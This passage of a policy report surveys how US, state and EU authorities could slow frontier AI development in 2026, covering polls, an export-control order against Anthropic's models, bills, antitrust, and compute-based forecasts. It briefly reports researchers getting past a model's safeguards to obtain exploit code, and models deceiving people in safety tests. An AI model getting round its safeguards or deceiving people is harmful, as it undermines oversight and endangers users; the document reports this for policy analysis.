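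David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that companies were free to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the essay was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to shape rules in their own favour. This is a fair answer to the first step, which needs no law. It is a weaker answer to the second, because competitors who agree to limit their output risk breaking antitrust law. Leicht and Singer (2026) note in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the president might use that law against them.

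Trump remained opposed to a slowdown. His administration had called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and the industry had helped promote the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement from the day after his inauguration, in which Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told him that "America Must Win the AI War". Companies that spent years warning of defeat by China now have to persuade the same officials that going slower is safe. Beijing dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering".

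Critics outside the industry were more skeptical of Amodei than of the danger he described. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but points out that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. His best argument is about the evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors are there because the government requires it. Evaluators paid a fifth as much as the staff around them would eventually apply for jobs at the company, and evaluators on comparable pay would depend on funders with a stake in its success. Karpf thinks the arrangement would resemble the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose false accounts it approved. Amodei was not proposing pure self-regulation, since he wanted governments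 to impose evaluators on his competitors, but until they do, Anthropic can withdraw the access it has given.

By mid-September each group was asking another to act. The employees had petitioned the federal government, and the White House thought companies could restrain themselves. Even the legislators who sponsored three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework among themselves, in a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September.

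### Polls on pauses and bans

Support for a pause is broad, but its size depends on how the question is worded. After the 2023 letter, the polling company YouGov asked Americans about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and about 60% were in favour. In the same month, the research organisation Rethink Priorities put a more neutral question to about 2,400 American adults, of whom 51% were in favour and 25% against.

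The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, shortly before it published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It found that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI at all or before it was shown to be safe and controllable, while 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and the 64% includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept superintelligence after enough testing. Even so, the gap between 64% and 5% is too large for the poll's wording alone to explain.

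This is compatible with the CBS News poll, in which Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it, because the two questions differ. Someone can want better medical software next year but no superintelligence at all. The narrow ban that the 2025 signatories proposed would therefore probably be more popular than a freeze on all advances.

In an AP-NORC poll of October 2026, 64% of respondents said AI was developing "too fast". According to *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), majorities of each party, every age group, and both men and women held this view.

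There is much less evidence that any of this decides elections. Through 2025, very few Americans named AI when Gallup asked them about the country's most important problem. By September 2026, members of Congress were pressing the Speaker to keep the House in session to act on AI, and Berkowitz reported that they saw a chance to gain politically before the November midterms. Democrats then won both houses, but that is weak evidence about AI's effect on the vote, because few voters thought either party had an advantage on the issue. A restriction could also lose votes. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, so a law that stopped development would probably reduce many people's retirement savings.

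### Does an accident produce restriction?

Many people who expect governments to restrict AI expect them to do so after a "warning shot", an accident that frightens the public but from which society can recover. The idea resembles the "Sputnik moment" that Goertzel and Pitt described in 2012, except that the event that persuades people is a failure instead of an achievement. Accidents have sometimes led governments to act. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland describes how the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 ended more than a decade of deadlock in Congress over oil-spill liability, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later.

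The events of 2026 are the best test so far, and they produced many voluntary promises. OpenAI paused some training and said it would delay going public because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators and later delayed training its next model. It also began to test a 14-day limit on using new models to build their successors. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes this as a trial version of the speed limit Amodei wants in law.

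The events also led to more proposals for legislation. Sanders introduced his bill to ban superintelligence in September. In November, Amodei (2026) published principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five of them: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and powers to pace the frontier. The United States and China also opened a dialogue on AI. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, had urged them to discuss loss of control and the speed of development at their September talks, though it expected no treaty.

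Congress had passed no binding restriction on frontier development by early December. The strongest action the federal government took against a developer in 2026 was an order in June that kept Anthropic's best models off the market for about three weeks before officials reversed it. The order preceded the July incident and followed a report that users could bypass a model's safeguards. Officials acted within days because they feared misuse and hacking, which are familiar risks to national security agencies.

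This evidence suggests that a warning shot changes what people say much faster than it changes the law. Other causes also contributed to the change in what people said. Anthropic had called for a pause mechanism seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the incident, and Amodei gave the acceleration of AI research as his first reason.

It's still too early to reject the thesis. If Congress took as long to pass a law as it did after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the law would arrive in December 2027. The July incident was also a mild test, because it left no victims and caused little damage. People could interpret it to suit what they already believed more easily than they could a coastline covered in oil. Amodei saw a near miss, while Parekh called it "growing pains".

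Even a worse accident might not cause a halt. Frightened officials could restrict public access to the best models but let development continue in secure government facilities, especially if they thought China was close behind. An accident in one country may also do little to persuade another country. Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks Beijing's position may change as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models, which suggests that an American accident would not be enough. Seventeen months is also a long time to wait when people fear AI because of its speed. Amodei forecasts an attack on the whole internet between March and September 2027.

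American politics will become somewhat more favourable to restriction when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. But Trump can veto legislation until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Until then, a restriction he opposes would need many Republican votes or have to come from a state or a court.

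## Legal powers that could stop a developer

The US government can force a developer to withdraw a frontier model within hours, as it showed in June 2026, but no American statute clearly lets it stop a developer from training one. Its current powers cover sales, use by foreigners, exports of chips and the construction of data centres. To stop training, the government would probably need a new law, and at least one bill in Congress would grant that power.

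### The export-control order of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

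Officials acted because of a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new, though Anthropic was testing its own product and had a strong incentive to return it to sale.

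The government could move this fast because it used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs an export licence. The letter takes effect at once, whereas a general rule usually requires a published draft and a comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad. The department could also act alone. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

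The government also lifted the restrictions quickly. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and a group of trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also rejects more harmless requests. The terms did not limit the size or ability of Anthropic's next model.

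The government treated OpenAI more gently. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump had signed an executive order in early June telling agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before broader release. On 26 June OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, offered it only to a small group of partners. The company objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The Commerce Department approved the launch after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday*. The public got the model on 9 July (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but by the time it agreed to the two-week delay, the government had already shut down a competitor's best products.

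The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) described the framework in *The Many Open Questions* as a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Such a system can delay a release without a statute, as long as companies would rather wait than fight it. It would be a poor way to impose a halt, because a company facing closure would have little to lose by going to court.

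The June order stopped a product but barely affected research. Anthropic's American staff could keep working with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its older models stayed on sale, and nobody needs an export licence to train a model in the United States with American staff. The main effect on research was that employees who were neither citizens nor permanent residents lost access to the company's best models for two weeks. Rozenshtein warned that such a restriction could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards and would, over time, make foreign talent hard to recruit. A permanent version that covered every American developer would probably slow research a good deal, and it would help foreign laboratories to hire.

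Anthropic argued that if officials applied the same standard to everyone, they would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Even then, developers could have continued training models.

### Whether using a model abroad is an export

The order's legal basis was weak in places, and no court has tested it. The Commerce Department relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in the department's own regulations, lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, which examined both provisions in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), knew of no precedent for using them against every foreigner.

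It is also unclear, more basically, whether a person in Toronto who types a question into Fable 5 has received an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary use of a model probably isn't a release, because the user sees the answer but not the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the source code. The regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

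The government's best argument for treating a chatbot's answers as deemed exports is that rivals can use them for distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training their own system on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this to its models. But if the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make object code a deemed export, it's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answer one. The government has a much stronger case for controlling a model's weights, since anyone who obtains them can run the model.

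Congress has also acted as if the department lacked this power. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote use of controlled items (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, concludes in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the House text could give the department clear authority over access to American models. The narrower Senate text covers only rented computing infrastructure, so it would apply to a foreign company that trains a model on rented American chips but probably not to one that only uses Claude.

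Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing partly that the order exceeded the department's powers. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the legal question remains open. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to ask courts to overturn an agency's action as arbitrary. In a future challenge, a developer would have to argue instead that the department had exceeded its statute or violated the Constitution.

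Officials can use export law to keep a model from foreigners and chips from foreign developers. But even a complete victory for the department would give them no obvious way to stop an American company from training models on American chips at home.

### Emergency powers and the Defense Production Act

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed ways to slow frontier development and wrote that the government could already require this "with essentially no further preparation". Readers asked which law would allow it. People repeatedly suggest two laws, but a court would have to interpret either one broadly for it to apply.

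Once a president declares a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, starting the same day. When an American company trains a model in its own data centre in Texas, there is no obvious foreign interest. Government lawyers could point to foreign shareholders or imported chips, but the link would be weak. According to the Harvard Law Review, IEEPA is an even weaker basis than export law for restricting access to a model, because an amendment to it protects the exchange of "informational materials". A review in Lawfare examined whether a president could make developers submit their models for vetting. It dismissed IEEPA fairly quickly and left the Defense Production Act as the main candidate.

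The courts have also become less willing to read IEEPA broadly. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the president's power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to impose tariffs. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) notes that six justices agreed on the reading of the text, but only three also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an executive action of vast economic importance needs clear authorisation from Congress. The case was about tariffs, so it doesn't settle what IEEPA allows for AI. But an order to shut down frontier training would also have vast economic importance, and IEEPA doesn't mention computing.

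Even after the ruling, IEEPA expressly lets a president prohibit imports. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a president who declared a suitable emergency could try to ban their import. This drastic step would limit future training more surely than an order aimed at a single model, but developers would still have the chips they had already installed.

An unlawful order can still have an effect before a court ends it. The IEEPA tariffs were in force for about a year before the Supreme Court struck them down. President Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills, which no statute authorized, lasted less than two months before the Court ended it. A legally doubtful order against AI developers might therefore delay them by a few weeks to a year, which is far short of a halt.

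The Defense Production Act of 1950 looks more promising because it deals with production inside the United States. President Biden used it in October 2023 to make companies report on the training and safety testing of very large models (Bloomberg Law, *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight*, 2023). The order did not stop anyone from training, but a 2025 brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, still argued that parts of it exceeded the act. Trump had already revoked the order on his first day back in office.

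The act also lets a president put defence contracts ahead of other work and allocate materials, services and facilities. In 1951 the agency that administered the act's controls banned the manufacture of colour television sets, officially to save scarce materials for the Korean War, and did not fully lift the ban until 1953. The government could similarly declare advanced chips scarce and assign them to defence work, leaving a developer none for its next model. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that Congress designed this power to make factories produce more, so using it to make data centres do less would reverse its purpose. The 1951 ban suggests, however, that the power can also be used to restrict production.

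To control a civilian market in this way, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot meet defence needs otherwise without serious disruption. AI chips are in short supply, so that finding would not be absurd. A court might still reject it if officials had said publicly that their real aim was to slow AI down. A government that values AI for defence is also more likely to use the act to get more AI than to slow its development. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to invoke the act against Anthropic to obtain the company's models on the military's terms.

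The Institute for Law & AI's legal memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* reviews these and other statutes and concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly require new legislation. A ban on training goes further than licensing, so it would be at least as likely to require new legislation.

### Bills before Congress

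Several members of Congress have proposed such legislation, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft. None had become law as of 4 December 2026.

| Proposal | Stage | Main powers | Could it stop training? | Where the line falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Introduced September 2026 | Permanent ban on superintelligence and on systems with "precursor" traits; pause on advanced AI until a new department has rules in place | Yes | At human level, and below it for precursor traits and the pause |
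| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for harm to third parties; limits on how fast capability grows | Possibly, if officials set the limit close to zero | No fixed level |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Proposed | Approval before release of an advanced model | Not directly | No fixed level; depends on danger |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Proposed, then revised | Evaluations and a power to block dangerous models; no binding safety standards | Not directly | No fixed level; depends on danger |
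| Anthropic's draft | Circulated privately; leaked October 2026 | Government could block a model if it showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Unlikely | No fixed level; depends on danger |

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the only one of these measures written to stop development. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. This definition is much broader than the usual meaning of the word because it includes AI that only equals people. Press reports on the bill's launch described the ban as covering AI that "exceeds" human ability. The difference would matter in court, because under the narrower wording a developer could lawfully build human-level AI as long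 as it went no further.

The ban on precursor traits would probably take effect well before a system reached either line. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of these traits: a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Researchers have caught current models deceiving people in safety tests. Reason magazine accordingly titled its November article on the bill *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. How much of today's AI the ban covered would depend on how strictly regulators interpreted the traits, since almost any chatbot can be made to say something false.

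The pause is the part most likely to slow development soon. Most regulatory laws let companies carry on as before until the new agency has written its rules, so delay helps them. Here, development of advanced AI would stop first and resume only once a new cabinet-level department was running, with rules and a process for reviewing models. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010, took a year to open and longer to issue its main mortgage rules. A department that had to hire AI experts and invent tests for dangerous models could easily take two or three years. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by delaying appointments.

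People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution. These penalties would deter developers, but defendants could challenge the ban because the Constitution requires a criminal law to give fair notice of what it forbids. Experts disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra has reached human level, so an engineer could reasonably claim not to have known whether the ban covered a model. A ban on training above a stated amount of compute would be easier to defend, because a company can calculate its compute use in advance.

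Developers might also argue that a ban violates their freedom of speech. In the 1990s a federal appeals court treated the source code of an encryption program as protected speech, and companies could try to extend that reasoning to AI. They would have a better argument for a model's algorithms or answers than for its weights, which no person reads or writes. Courts tend to defer to Congress on national security, so a ban that Congress had clearly enacted would be much more likely to survive a court challenge than a letter from the Commerce Department.

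The other congressional proposals are milder. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Because the bills focus on danger, the government could block a system far below human level, such as one that is excellent at hacking but poor at most office work, and allow a safe human-level system. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to controlling development itself, since officials could limit how fast capability grew. Such a limit is meant to slow progress rather than halt it, though, and most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

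Anthropic's draft would be the hardest for a government to use. Officials could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in October after Politico published the text. Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill then before Congress. Under this requirement the government would have to make its case first, whereas in June it acted first and Anthropic had to persuade it to relent. The draft would also override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough".

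The Sanders bill was unlikely to pass when its sponsors introduced it, because Republicans controlled Congress and could not agree even on weaker rules, according to *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the Congress that meets in January. Such a ban would target the research process, which no existing American legal power covers. It would be hard to define because AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

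### States, towns and data centres

State and local governments have few powers over AI models but considerable power over data centre construction. A frontier data centre needs land, water and a very large supply of electricity, and local officials can refuse permission for any of them. In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year ban on new data centres after residents objected to a large project. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on large data centres in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a federal bill in March 2026 to pause construction across the country.

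Local moratoria on data centre construction can take effect within weeks, and opponents usually have to challenge them under state planning law. But a company that already has its permits and has started building can often finish, and a moratorium does not affect chips in existing data centres. Because very large sites take a long time to build, a ban on new projects might not noticeably reduce the supply of compute for about two years.

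Companies blocked in one place can also build elsewhere. Singapore paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 until 2022, and developers built across the border in Johor, Malaysia, which became one of the fastest-growing data-centre markets in Asia. A company refused by one American county can try thousands of others. Local moratoria could raise costs and cause delays, but only a national one would seriously limit American compute, and even then companies could build abroad.

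States can also regulate developers directly. California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither state can order a company to stop training just because its model is too capable. If a state tried, developers would move the training to a neighbouring state. The state would probably also have to fight the federal government in court, because Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

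### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest AI law in force in any large Western market, and it has raised developers' costs without stopping their work. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about a fiftieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have kept training models far above the threshold.

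Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though the company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. But the act applies to models that companies put on the European market and exempts research and development before a model is released there. An American developer could therefore stop selling in Europe and continue training models in the United States.

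Italy provided a small example before the act existed. At the end of March 2023, its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned about four weeks later, after the company added privacy notices and an age check. As with Fable 5, a regulator quickly stopped access to a product and allowed it again after the developer made modest changes. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the order, and the ban had no visible effect on OpenAI's later models.

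A law of this kind could contribute to a halt only if compliance became so expensive, or access to customers so uncertain, that investors stopped funding new models. Europe's rules could do that alone only if Europe made up a much larger share of developers' revenue.

### Antitrust law and a joint slowdown

Developers could also agree among themselves to stop, but American antitrust law makes that risky. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to Elon Musk's xAI. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

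On the public record, the suit looks weak. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements among competitors that restrain trade, and the Supreme Court has held since 2007 that plaintiffs need more than parallel behaviour to suggest an agreement. When Musk wrote "Dario is right", he didn't commit his company to anything. The law also protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, even if the regulation would help them against competitors. The plaintiffs would have a better case if they found private messages in which the companies had agreed on dates or limits.

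A pacing agreement would be much more exposed to antitrust liability, even if everyone who signed it sincerely feared a catastrophe. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that agreed to delay their models for safety would be making a similar argument, and customers who successfully sued them could collect three times their losses.

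Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety, while Sam Altman has said that safety work does not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would make a government lawsuit less likely, but it would not bind private plaintiffs such as the chatbot subscribers.

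The Defense Production Act offers a way around antitrust law without new legislation. It allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence, and companies that keep to the approved terms can use this as a defence in an antitrust case. The Federal Emergency Management Agency arranged such an agreement in 2020 to let manufacturers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate during the pandemic. The attorney general would have to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work, and officials would have to supervise the companies' meetings. A president who wanted a joint slowdown could probably make one legal this way, at least among American developers willing to join.

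## How far a restriction would slow capability

How much a restriction would slow developers depends on what it restricts. A ban on sales may barely affect research, as was the case with the June 2026 order against Anthropic. A limit on compute directly constrains research, and a few researchers have tried to calculate how much it would slow progress.

### From compute to capability

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% reliability finishes about half of the software tasks that take a person two hours. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled roughly every seven months.

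Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to that trend if compute grew more slowly. They start from this equation:

Y = F(AC)

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute that goes into training a model, and A stands for the quality of the methods. A developer that doubles A gains as much as one that doubles C. Methods improve according to a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

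dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup>E<sup>λ</sup>

Here E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. A larger λ means extra experiments help more, and a larger β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as methods improve.

If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Methods can therefore keep improving exponentially only while experimental compute keeps growing exponentially. Algorithmic progress, which is often counted as a separate input from compute, depends on compute in this model, so a limit on compute slows it too. Since the time horizon and compute have both grown at steady rates, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute, so halving compute growth would also halve growth in the time horizon.

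This holds only if multiplying training compute by ten lengthens the horizon by the same factor for small and large models. The researchers checked this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose members differ in size but share nearly the same methods. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, and about 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its compute. They estimate that ten times the training compute lengthens the horizon about 2.8-fold.

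Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive. They had only two model families, they inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores, and the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. The test also doesn't cover the equation for methods, which matters just as much to the conclusion.

When the model is applied to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, AI with a one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would arrive seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the levelling-off is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years rather than two.

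Progress since then has been faster than the rate the model starts from. In April 2026 Kokotajlo (2026), who runs the AI Futures Project, put the doubling time at four months, and his colleague Eli Lifland put it at four and a half. The METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities AI needs for research were still growing fast and had become harder to test. The proportional rule can explain a four-month doubling time only if compute growth sped up by three-quarters, and Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth a year shows no sign of that. Something else probably contributed, perhaps reasoning models or AI's own help with research, and a compute limit might not slow that part of progress as much.

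Whether horizons on test tasks carry over to real work is also disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If he's right, human-level AI is further away than the trend suggests, and a restriction would have more time to take effect before anyone built it.

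### Two illustrations

Suppose a government halves the growth of compute when the best models have a horizon of 16 hours, or two working days. Under the proportional rule, a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months. Reaching 167 hours, about one working month, takes 3.4 doublings, so it would take about 47 months instead of 24, a delay of nearly two years. With a four-month doubling time, it would take about 27 months instead of 14. The same proportional cut delays progress by fewer months when AI is improving faster.

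The proportional rule depends partly on staff numbers, because researchers come up with ideas as well as run experiments. Whitfill and colleagues tried a version of the model in which OpenAI's research staff kept growing by 60% a year. Halving compute growth then cut growth in the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so the assumption about staff matters little for a moderate slowdown.

Now suppose the government freezes compute at its current amount but lets research continue. Experiments stop growing, while new ideas keep getting harder to find. If g is the growth rate of methods when the freeze begins and t is the number of years since then, the growth rate falls to

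g / (1 + βgt)

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods currently improve about 3.5-fold a year, which makes g about 1.25. With β set at 1, methods would improve 2.25-fold in the first year of the freeze but only about 21% in the fifth. Over five years they would improve about 7-fold, compared with 525-fold at the current rate.

For the time horizon, this means growth from 16 hours to about 39, or from two working days to one working week. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached about three working years. So a compute freeze alone would slow progress steeply but not halt it, although by the fifth year the horizon would be growing by only about 9% a year, which many people might not distinguish from a halt.

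These numbers are rough because the confidence interval for the 3.5-fold estimate runs from about twofold to 37-fold, and β is not known precisely. Methods improve about 17-fold in five years if β is 0.5 and a little under fourfold if β is 2, but progress slows sharply in all three cases.

### Limits on compute and bans on research

The same equations give a rough idea of what other restrictions would do. The table uses a 2025 estimate by Ho and Whitfill, which Whitfill and colleagues cite, that λ/β is about 0.95 at OpenAI, and assumes that AI does not take over the research.

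| Restriction | Long-run growth of the time horizon |
|---|---|
| Half the usual growth in all compute | Half the old rate |
| A freeze on training compute, while experiments keep growing | About half the old rate |
| A ban on research into methods, while training compute keeps growing | About half the old rate |
| A freeze on all compute, with research allowed | Falls towards zero |
| A freeze on all compute and a ban on research | None |
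| A cut in capability research from 64% to 15% of compute, while total compute keeps growing | The old rate, after a one-off delay of about 11 months |

Only a full freeze combined with a research ban produces a strict halt. A limit on training runs is the easiest restriction to write into law, but it doesn't restrict experiments, and Whitfill and colleagues assume that training uses only about a tenth of the compute a developer devotes to research and development. A research ban would be much harder to enforce, because inspectors can't count ideas the way they can count chips.

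A government could slow capability by restricting how companies use their chips. The simplest pause in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require developers to use all their compute to serve outside customers, so they would keep earning money but have no compute left for training or experiments. The project sees two weaknesses in this pause: companies might generate training data before it began, and human engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

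Milder versions would limit research to a share of compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers log how they use their chips and let an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute to make models more capable. They roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress driven by AI's own research, by about a year. The Whitfill model implies nearly the same delay. A cut from 64% to 15% leaves developers with a little under a quarter of their research compute, and at fivefold annual growth they regain the lost amount in about 11 months. Progress then returns to its earlier pace, though the delay remains. To keep slowing developers down, a government would have to keep lowering the share or cap the amount of compute instead.

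How much a law requiring safety research would slow capability depends heavily on its wording. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) modelled a regulator that makes a company do more safety research. More capable systems arrive later if the extra compute comes out of capability research, but not if it comes out of the compute that serves customers. A legislature could therefore require a great deal of safety research without slowing capability.

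Governments could also limit the use of AI in research, for instance by making companies wait before they use a new model to develop its successor. Amodei has suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work, which is close to human-level AI, by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide distributions, and he assumed the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it stayed in force throughout.

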